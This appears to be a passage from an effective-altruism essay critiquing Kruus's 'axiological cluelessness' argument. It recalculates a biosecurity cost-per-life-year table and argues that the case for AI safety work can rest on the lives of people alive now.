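Most arguments for giving priority to preventing extinction assume that future lives will be good on the whole. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) questions this because forecasts quickly become unreliable. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. People may therefore know nothing about whether the world will contain more happiness than suffering in a million years, which Kruus calls *strong axiological cluelessness*. In that case, good and bad futures are equally likely, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of people alive now.

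Kruus tests what this would mean for a $250 billion programme to prevent biological catastrophes, using estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. The cost of saving one year of life is

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the programme, N is the expected number of catastrophes this century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes, here 0.01. If future lives are good, L is 10¹⁶. If only people alive now count, L is 4 × 10¹¹, or 50 years for each of eight billion people. GiveWell's top charities save a life-year for about $100.

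| Expected catastrophes this century (N) | Cost per life-year if future lives are good | Cost if only people alive now count, as published by Kruus | The same cost, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $32 to $126 | $3,125 to $12,500 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $4,509 to $12,626 | $446,000 to $1.25 million |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $7,891 to $394,571 | $781,000 to $39 million |

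The published figures are 99 times too low. They match the formula only if R is 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, instead of 0.01. Kruus concluded that the health charities were better value on all but the most favourable estimates. With the correction, the health charities are at least 30 times better value on every estimate.

Kruus also finds that a 50.1% chance of a good future rather than a bad one is enough to make the programme better value than the health charities on most of the estimates. This result seems to contain the same mistake. With R at 0.01 and Kruus's other assumptions, the chance would have to be about 81%. Doubt about the value of the future therefore matters much more than Kruus's figures imply.

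These results do not apply directly to AI. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some AI catastrophes would leave a long-lasting civilisation under AI control, so safety work could improve the future even if the future is bad on balance. Kruus finds this argument reasonably robust but thinks such lasting improvements may be hard to achieve.

The case for AI safety may not depend on counting future generations. Suppose the chance that AI will kill everyone this century is 10%, and a project lowers it to 9.9%. Counting only people alive now, the project saves 400 million life-years on average, so it does at least as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities if it costs $40 billion or less. If the original chance is 0.1% and the project also cuts it by a hundredth, the cost limit is $400 million. But a project that raises the chance from 10% to 10.1% destroys as many life-years as the first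 project saves, so even someone who cares only about people alive now has to know whether the work raises or lowers the risk.

### What parity would establish

If AI safety is only as uncertain as other causes, people should apply the same standard to all of them. A donor who rejects AI safety because its effects on the distant future are unknown cannot ignore such effects when buying malaria nets. It would also be inconsistent for a defender of AI safety to set aside unforeseeable harms to future generations while counting trillions of future lives among the benefits.

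Some people ask why different causes should share a standard, since nobody expects donors to art museums to justify their gifts in the same way as donors to animal charities. The wild animal essay argues that effective altruists claim to care impartially about everyone, so they should be able to compare causes by the same rules.

Even if AI safety work were exactly as uncertain as other causes, that would not show that it does good. Uncertainty about the effects of bed nets does not make a safety test more likely to prevent a catastrophe. The wild animal essay concludes that either wild animal welfare is not uniquely intractable or everything is intractable. The parity reply leaves the same choice for AI safety, so someone who accepts it can support both AI safety and global health, or doubt both.
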